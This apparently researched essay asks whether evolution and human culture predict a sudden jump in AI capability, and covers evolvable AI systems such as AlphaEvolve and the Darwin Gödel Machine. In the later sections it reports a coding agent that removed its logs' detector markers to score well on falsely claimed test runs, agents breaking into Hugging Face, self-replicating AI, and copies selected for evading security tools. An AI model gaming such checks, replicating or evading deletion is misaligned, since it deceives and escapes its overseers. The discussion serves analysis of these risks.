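The last step follows from how gradient descent works. Each gradient step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, and developers don't periodically erase the network during training. They do usually start a new model from random parameters, which discards the previous model's training. But if each training run uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier runs together use only 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing them perfectly would give a small, one-time gain.

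Some researchers have built training procedures with two levels, in which an outer process searches for networks that learn well and an inner process trains each one. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. He puts the corresponding ratio for evolution at about a billion. Later researchers removed nearly all of the method's inner computation and got about the same results.

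The figure of 100,000 is much less secure than the rest of the argument. It depends on counting one brain update as equal to a whole generation of selection, and the one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. The advantage of culture falls from about 120,000-fold to 200-fold if a brain update adds one bit and a generation of selection adds 600, the upper limit that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a species with an effective population size of 10,000. Culture would still be faster, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

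The archaeological record also suggests that saving some knowledge was not enough for rapid progress. If culture had been 100,000 times faster than evolution from the beginning, 20 years of culture would have matched two million years of evolution. Yet early humans made much the same hand axes for over a million years, probably learning how from one another. Either they passed on far less knowledge than Pope assumes, or rapid progress needed something besides passing it on.

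### Why learning does not enter the genome

Learning changes the connections between neurons, and no known process writes those changes into the DNA of eggs or sperm. The genome is also too small to hold them. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 1,000 connections, and it takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron each connection leads to, a complete wiring list needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 500,000 times the six billion bits the human genome can hold.

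A genome can hold rules for growing a brain, such as which kinds of cell should connect, but not the finished wiring. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He suggested that it might help, because a short rule has to work in many circumstances and cannot simply record the details of one.

Learning can still influence which genes spread, an idea known as the Baldwin effect. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it with a simulation of 1,000 organisms. Each organism had 20 switches. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations was useful, so getting 19 switches right was no better than getting none right.

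A gene set each switch to the right position, set it to the wrong one, or left it open. At the start, half of the genes left their switches open, and the rest were evenly divided between right and wrong. Each organism then had 1,000 tries at setting its open switches at random. If it found the useful combination, it stopped. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 + 19n/1,000

where n was the number of tries it had left. An organism born with the right combination scored 20, one that found it after 500 tries scored 10.5, and one that never found it scored 1. Children received a mixture of their parents' genes, with the open switches still open, and had to do all the learning again.

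Without learning, only about one random organism in a million would have the right combination of switches. A population of 1,000 would produce one roughly every 1,000 generations, and recombination would usually break up the combination in the next generation. With learning, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no switch fixed in the wrong position. At the starting proportions, one organism should find the combination about every two generations. Organisms with more switches already right tend to find it sooner and have more children, so selection can favour a partly correct genome.

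Wrong settings nearly disappeared within a few dozen generations, but many switches stayed open. By then, the selection pressure to fix them was weak, because an organism with five open switches needs about 32 tries, which reduces its score by only 3%.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem on which learning was bound to help, because a partly correct design was no better than a wrong one. When partly correct designs are useful, learning can slow evolution, since animals that learn well can thrive despite poor genes.

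Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, ran a more modern version with neural networks. They trained each network by gradient descent and chose parents by their performance after training, but the offspring inherited the parents' parameters from before training, with random changes. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. Selection had improved the starting point for learning without passing on what any network had learned.

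Using this search to produce only one trained network would waste computation, because it trains a population in every generation to save about 1,450 passes at the end. The search makes more sense when huge numbers of learners use the same starting point, as the members of a species do. This supports Pope's claim that evolution had an unusual arrangement, in which a slow outer process kept restarting a much faster inner one.

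### How much other animals pass on

Step 2 is too strong a claim about animals. Many species pass on information outside their genes, through chemical signals before birth, teaching by parents, and imitation by the young. Beavers leave their dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, which may help it imitate others.

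Theory suggests that even crude inheritance of this kind is valuable. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, modelled organisms that each choose between behaviours at random, with their own probabilities. Descendants occasionally shift their probabilities towards what their ancestors did. Suppose one behaviour leaves two offspring and another leaves one, and organisms start by choosing each half the time. Because the better behaviour leaves more descendants, it makes up two thirds of the choices in an average survivor's ancestry. If descendants adopt that proportion, the next two rounds raise it to four fifths and then eight ninths. Nakashima and Kobayashi proved that such updates follow the gradient of the population's fitness, even though no organism senses its environment or communicates with its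 contemporaries.

If passing on experience is so useful and so many animals can do some of it, why did the large gains that Pope describes take so long to appear? One answer is that animals' other ways of passing on experience convey much less than speech does. A young beaver inherits a dam, for example, but no line of beavers has kept improving the design.

Another answer is that our ancestors could already learn from one another well enough but had little worth passing on. Good imitators gain little from imitation until somebody works out how to make fire, and then they may gain a great deal within a few years. Language or trade could have had a similar effect. In that case the jump came from particular discoveries, and removing a barrier to inheritance was at most part of the cause.

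This affects AI forecasts because a training process that keeps everything it learns can still have an important discovery ahead of it. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why humans rose so quickly, and biologists do not know this well enough to rule out a discovery of this kind as the cause. The same ignorance weakens Soares's inference, which holds only if the human jump had a cause that AI development shares.

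### What AI systems still lose

A model's parameters change during training but not during ordinary use. A user can explain a new method to a chatbot, correct its mistakes and watch it apply the method properly, but unless the system has saved some record, the user will have to explain the method again in the next conversation. Similarly, an animal without culture can learn during its life but doesn't pass on what it has learned.

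Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, bases his reply to Pope on this loss. He argues that scientific progress requires three things: producing and sharing ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them. He thinks Pope considered only the first. Language models already take in enormous numbers of human ideas, so they do not need the improvement in transmission that early humans did. But Byrnes judged that, as of early 2025, publicly available models had no lasting way to select and accumulate ideas of their own, and could do so only within one context or during training. He thought this limit partly tied them to existing human knowledge.

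His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. Proof-checking software can reliably check an AI system's work in formal mathematics, but people developed mathematics without it. They relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together, and that sense also works in law, economics and military strategy, where no such software exists.

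If Byrnes is right, AI still has a transition ahead, from systems that mostly absorb knowledge to systems that keep extending it in any field. He thinks the transition will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how developers will train advanced AI, and his argument does not rely on it.

A rough calculation shows how much learning could be lost. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model then processes a trillion tokens a day for 200 days. It processes about 13 times as many tokens in use as in training, but each token takes only about a third as much computation. Use therefore takes about 4.4 times as much computation as training.

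If the developer could turn all of it into lasting improvement as efficiently as training does, effective computation would grow 5.4-fold. Under the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, that corresponds to about 11 points on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. This would be a substantial gain, but far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's account of evolution.

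The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Millions of conversations repeat the same material, so a large part of the computation would teach a model nothing new. But some tokens record the results of real experiments, failed repairs or months of work inside a company, which no collection of public text contains. A small amount of such experience might be worth more than its share of the computation suggests.

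### Memory, further training and sharing between copies

Developers have several ways to preserve what a model learns during use. The simplest is to save notes. Chatbots and coding agents can now store facts about a user or a project and read them in later conversations, much as writing let people keep knowledge outside their heads. But the notes a model reads have to fit into its context. If it writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each of 10,000 conversations, it will have ten million tokens, ten times what a million-token context can hold, so it must choose which notes to read. Saving notes also leaves the model's general skills unchanged.

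Changing a model's parameters would preserve more of what it learns. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a method called SEAL, in which a language model reads a new passage, writes its own training examples from it and then trains on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passages alone. But when it learned several passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it has been a problem for neural networks since the 1980s.

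A model can learn lasting things from new material, but continually updating itself can damage its existing abilities. Retraining on old and new material together reduces the damage but takes more computation. A developer also has to check that each change is safe and does not expose one user's private information to another. These are reasons to collect new experience and train on it in batches, which would make the gain arrive gradually.

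Passing knowledge from one model to another already works well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 reasoning model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained with its own large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47%. The model that learned from R1's work did better than the one that repeated the trial and error, and culture gives human children the same advantage.

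Copies of the same model can share what they learn even more directly, since each gradient step already combines what many copies have processed, and Sutton expected them to share experience of the world too. No organism can do this. Two people's brains, for example, are wired differently, so one person's connections would be useless in the other's brain.

These results support Pope's view of transmission, which AI developers made possible years ago and now use routinely. On accumulation they support Byrnes, since no method described here lets a model keep learning in every field without forgetting or supervision. Solving that problem could speed up progress noticeably. The calculation above suggests that recovering lost computation would bring a modest immediate gain, and that a larger one would have to come from new experience or from the models' own discoveries.

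### Whether the human case is evidence at all

Pope accepts that AI could still progress very fast. AI systems might take over much of AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments far more quickly than human scientists. He expects either process to produce a smaller jump than human culture did, because neither would suddenly make learning orders of magnitude faster than before.

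Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replies that both processes closely resemble culture. People worked out how to teach other people and made better teaching material. He asks why research would not speed up by orders of magnitude if AI systems could do the work of human researchers at computer speed and in many copies. He grants that they may take over one kind of task at a time. But farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so he would still consider a transition of a few years sharp.

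That forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research, which we cannot infer from evolution. The estimates so far, such as METR's 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models, fall far short of a speedup of orders of magnitude. But they are for systems that still need human researchers, so they do not rule out a larger effect once that changes.

The remaining disagreement is about what we can infer from the human jump. Pope claims that once we understand its cause and know that AI lacks it, evolution provides no evidence about a jump in AI. Mowshowitz answers that a slow, steady human rise over millions of years would surely have made a sudden jump in AI seem less likely, so the rapid rise that occurred must make one seem more likely.

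Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that learning processes generally tend to produce sudden jumps, and is sure that humans would have jumped if that is true. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, how much the human case should raise that probability depends on how likely the jump was without the tendency.

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Updated probability of a general tendency |
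|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Pope is in effect defending the first row. If the end of cultural loss made the jump certain, we learn nothing more from seeing it happen. Mowshowitz is right that anyone less sure of this explanation should update at least a little. Hand axes stayed nearly unchanged for a million years, which is a reason to be less sure because it suggests that cultural transmission alone did not make a rapid rise inevitable.

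## AI systems that are themselves varied and selected

Comparing a training run to evolution is only an analogy, because a network trained by gradient descent leaves no offspring and its traits don't spread through a population. Some researchers claim, however, that AI systems will soon form populations that literally evolve. If they do, some of the limits on evolution's pace would also apply to AI.

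### Copying, variation and success

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out minimal conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, their offspring must tend to inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry stresses that selection works just as well on software as on living things.

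Copying a model is not enough for evolution by selection, which also requires differences that copies can inherit. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, they all have the same parameters. Some copies may run longer than others, but they have no differences to pass on. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the variation has to come from something other than copying errors.

| System | What gets copied, and by whom | Source of variation | What determines success |
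|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Nothing | None | Does not apply |
| A company's successive models | Code, data and methods, by developers | Developers' changes | Test results and sales |
| Models that anyone can download | Parameters, by users | Further training by users | Users' preferences |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (described below) | An agent's code, by software that researchers run | Changes written by a language model | Scores on coding tests |
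| Tierra (described below) | Programs, by themselves | Copying errors | Competition for memory and processor time |

All but the first meet Lewontin's conditions at least loosely. But *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help. This is too strict as a condition for evolution in general, since modern maize evolved under cultivation and can hardly spread its seeds without farmers. The condition is sensible for evolution that people could not stop, because they can stop copying a program that depends on them.

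Biologists also object to how AI enthusiasts talk about evolution. Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026) calls their use of its concepts crude and ignorant. The complaint is fair when they use "evolve" to mean only "improve", or claim that people and their AI tools are merging into a new kind of organism. For that to happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, the combination would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its organisation as a unit, but children do not inherit a parent's pairing with a chatbot.

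### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, makes the most detailed case that AI could really evolve. It describes two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a goal, and the variants that copy themselves most become common.

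*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* gives Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, as an example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs spread first because they copied faster. They were followed by parasites that used other programs' copying instructions. Other programs then evolved immunity to the parasites or exploited them.

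Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that an ecosystem would produce intelligence. Ray's first program had 80 instructions, and one of the parasites needed only 45. Selection favoured copying that took little computation, and extra abilities spread only if they helped programs copy themselves this way. In Avida, a later system, conflict between hosts and parasites did lead to more complex programs, but its designers also rewarded programs for solving logic problems.

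Müller and his co-authors argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the researchers acknowledge that people still maintain AI systems and that developers' policies restrict open-ended evolution.

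### Which biological limits would lift

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that AI systems subject to variation and selection could evolve faster than organisms because they could improve by design and inherit acquired traits. The Brighter Side of News reports a third advantage from the paper, which is that lineages could exchange useful parts.

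Designing improvements would remove the limit that blind variation imposes. A random change to one character of a program usually breaks it or does nothing. A language model can read the program, guess why it fails and rewrite several parts at once, even when one part is useless without another, as beetle gene B was without gene A.

The inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. An AI agent that learns to check its work could add the check to its own code, and every copy made from that code would have it. *Instrumental succession* compares pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance because the words and phrases people use most often become part of the model. But that comparison is about a model inheriting what people have learned, while the evolvable-AI paper is about what AI systems learn.

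Bacteria often acquire genes from other lineages, including genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. AI developers can attach an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to an existing model, or merge two models by averaging their parameters. Merging generally works only if the models have the same structure and a common ancestor. Code is easier to share, because an agent can borrow a useful function from almost any other program.

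All of this makes useful variants easier to produce and pass on, but someone or something still has to find out which variants are better.

### Programs that a language model rewrites

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how far informed variation can go in the breeder scenario. It works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that gives any version a score.
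2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes.
4. The test runs the new version and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions, including some that differ from the leaders, and repeats the process from step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also sped up part of the software for training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

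AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals for this kind of work. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor from DeepMind, used a weaker language model and needed millions. In 2007 Yudkowsky thought genetic algorithms could write only very short programs. AlphaEvolve can improve programs hundreds of lines long because its language model never proposes most of the useless programs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to AI agents that write code. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines tasks it failed and rewrites part of its own program to create a new agent. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive.

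After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. Natural selection tends to eliminate poor designs, but the archive kept these, so the search could pass through them on the way to better ones.

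An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, therefore rates agents by how well their descendants do, much as dairy farmers judge a bull by his daughters' milk. The group reported that it produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computation.

### The cost of testing a candidate

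One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, or $275 per agent. A new agent appeared about every four hours, which is close to the generation time of Lenski's bacteria, but a flask of those bacteria produces hundreds of millions of new cells in that time. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains with only 80 agents because the changes were not random.

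Most of the work in such a loop is running and testing the candidates. Zhang and colleagues saved money by giving each agent ten tasks first, and more only if it did well. On small tests, scores depend more on luck. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50% chance of solving any task, the luckiest would solve about 58% of 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 percentage points is far too large to be luck, but a gain of five points could easily be.

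AlphaEvolve's designers considered it practical to spend about 100 hours of computation testing a single candidate. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems for which somebody can write an automatic test, which rules out much of science and business.

Testing would cost far more if each candidate were a new large model. At Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4, 80 candidates would cost about $39 billion. This is a good reason for the Darwin Gödel Machine to change only the program around its language model. Users can make cheaper variants by training existing models further or merging them, but those variants get most of their abilities from the original training.

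Time would also remain a limit. If an agent's score depended on a month-long project, 80 successive generations would take almost seven years, however many computers were available.

### Selection under human direction

People set the tests in all these loops, and critics of the evolvable-AI paper think this makes a decisive difference. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich replied that this depends on what selection favours and who controls reproduction. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, because companies and their customers mostly want obedient systems.

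By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine is also an example of domestication. Boudry points out that its designers chose the coding tests and that none of its agents reproduce on their own. Müller and his co-authors accept the distinction but find the comparison with animals too reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk or tameness, which did not help the animals escape, but the intelligence that AI developers select for could help an AI system do so.

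Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program, however strong, can only choose chess moves, while a coding agent works with files, commands and sometimes the test itself. Zhang and colleagues found a small example when they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. Their detector relied on special markers in the agents' logs, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

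Boudry says that deception would evolve only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed their deceptiveness to their offspring. One agent falls well short of that, but it does show that a breeder's own test can reward evasion, even if the agent has no wish to deceive. Boudry also notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so selection works against deception. This applies only to behaviour that the companies detect.

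Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because they cannot tell how the systems work by looking inside them. Testing can miss rare failures, since a system that passes 1,000 independent tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dog with one affects a single household.

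The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry quotes the evolvable-AI paper's argument that, with so many people choosing among these models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. He answers that many independent farmers bred medieval crops too, and that differing tastes make it less likely that all lineages will develop the same dangerous trait. If some users select models for evading filters, he blames the users' intentions, not blind evolution. He may be right about the cause, but that would not make such models easier to withdraw once people have copied them.

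### If copying escaped human control

The formula for the time to fixation does not fit today's AI, but it would apply to AI programs that copied themselves from one computer to another. Suppose 10,000 such programs each took a day to make a copy, and a new variant had a 10% advantage. The variant would take about 184 generations, or six months, to spread to all of them. If the programs could borrow code from one another, it could spread much faster.

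Attempts to delete the programs could speed this up. Suppose there are 100,000 copies, of which 100 can evade a security tool. The tool deletes 99% of the others, leaving 999 ordinary copies and the 100 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.1% to 9%. If the population grows back and the tool runs again, the share rises to 91%. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way, and the evolvable-AI paper warns that any imperfect control would have this effect. The calculation depends on some copies already differing in a way that protects them. If all 100,000 were identical, the survivors would have been spared by chance, and the tool would work equally well the next time.

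AI systems can already do some of the copying. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they did so by exploiting security flaws. They grant that this replication is not yet the result of evolution. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and set up a swarm of temporary workspaces. In the reader's account, the agents spread their activity across many machines, but no lineage accumulated inherited changes.

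Such programs would also need suitable hardware. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes and needs several high-end chips to run, whereas a computer virus can fit on almost any machine. These requirements would limit the population and make large copies easier to notice. As in Tierra, selection might then favour smaller programs, even if they were less capable.

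Boudry thinks that someone will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and supports banning it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The evolvable-AI paper describes a less comforting precedent, in which cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis and the oxygen they released made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. Those organisms were not the cyanobacteria's hosts, so killing them did not stop the cyanobacteria from spreading.

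It is hard to judge how close AI is to this kind of evolution because nobody has agreed on how to measure it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model and set measurable thresholds for when that system can evolve well enough to need special controls.
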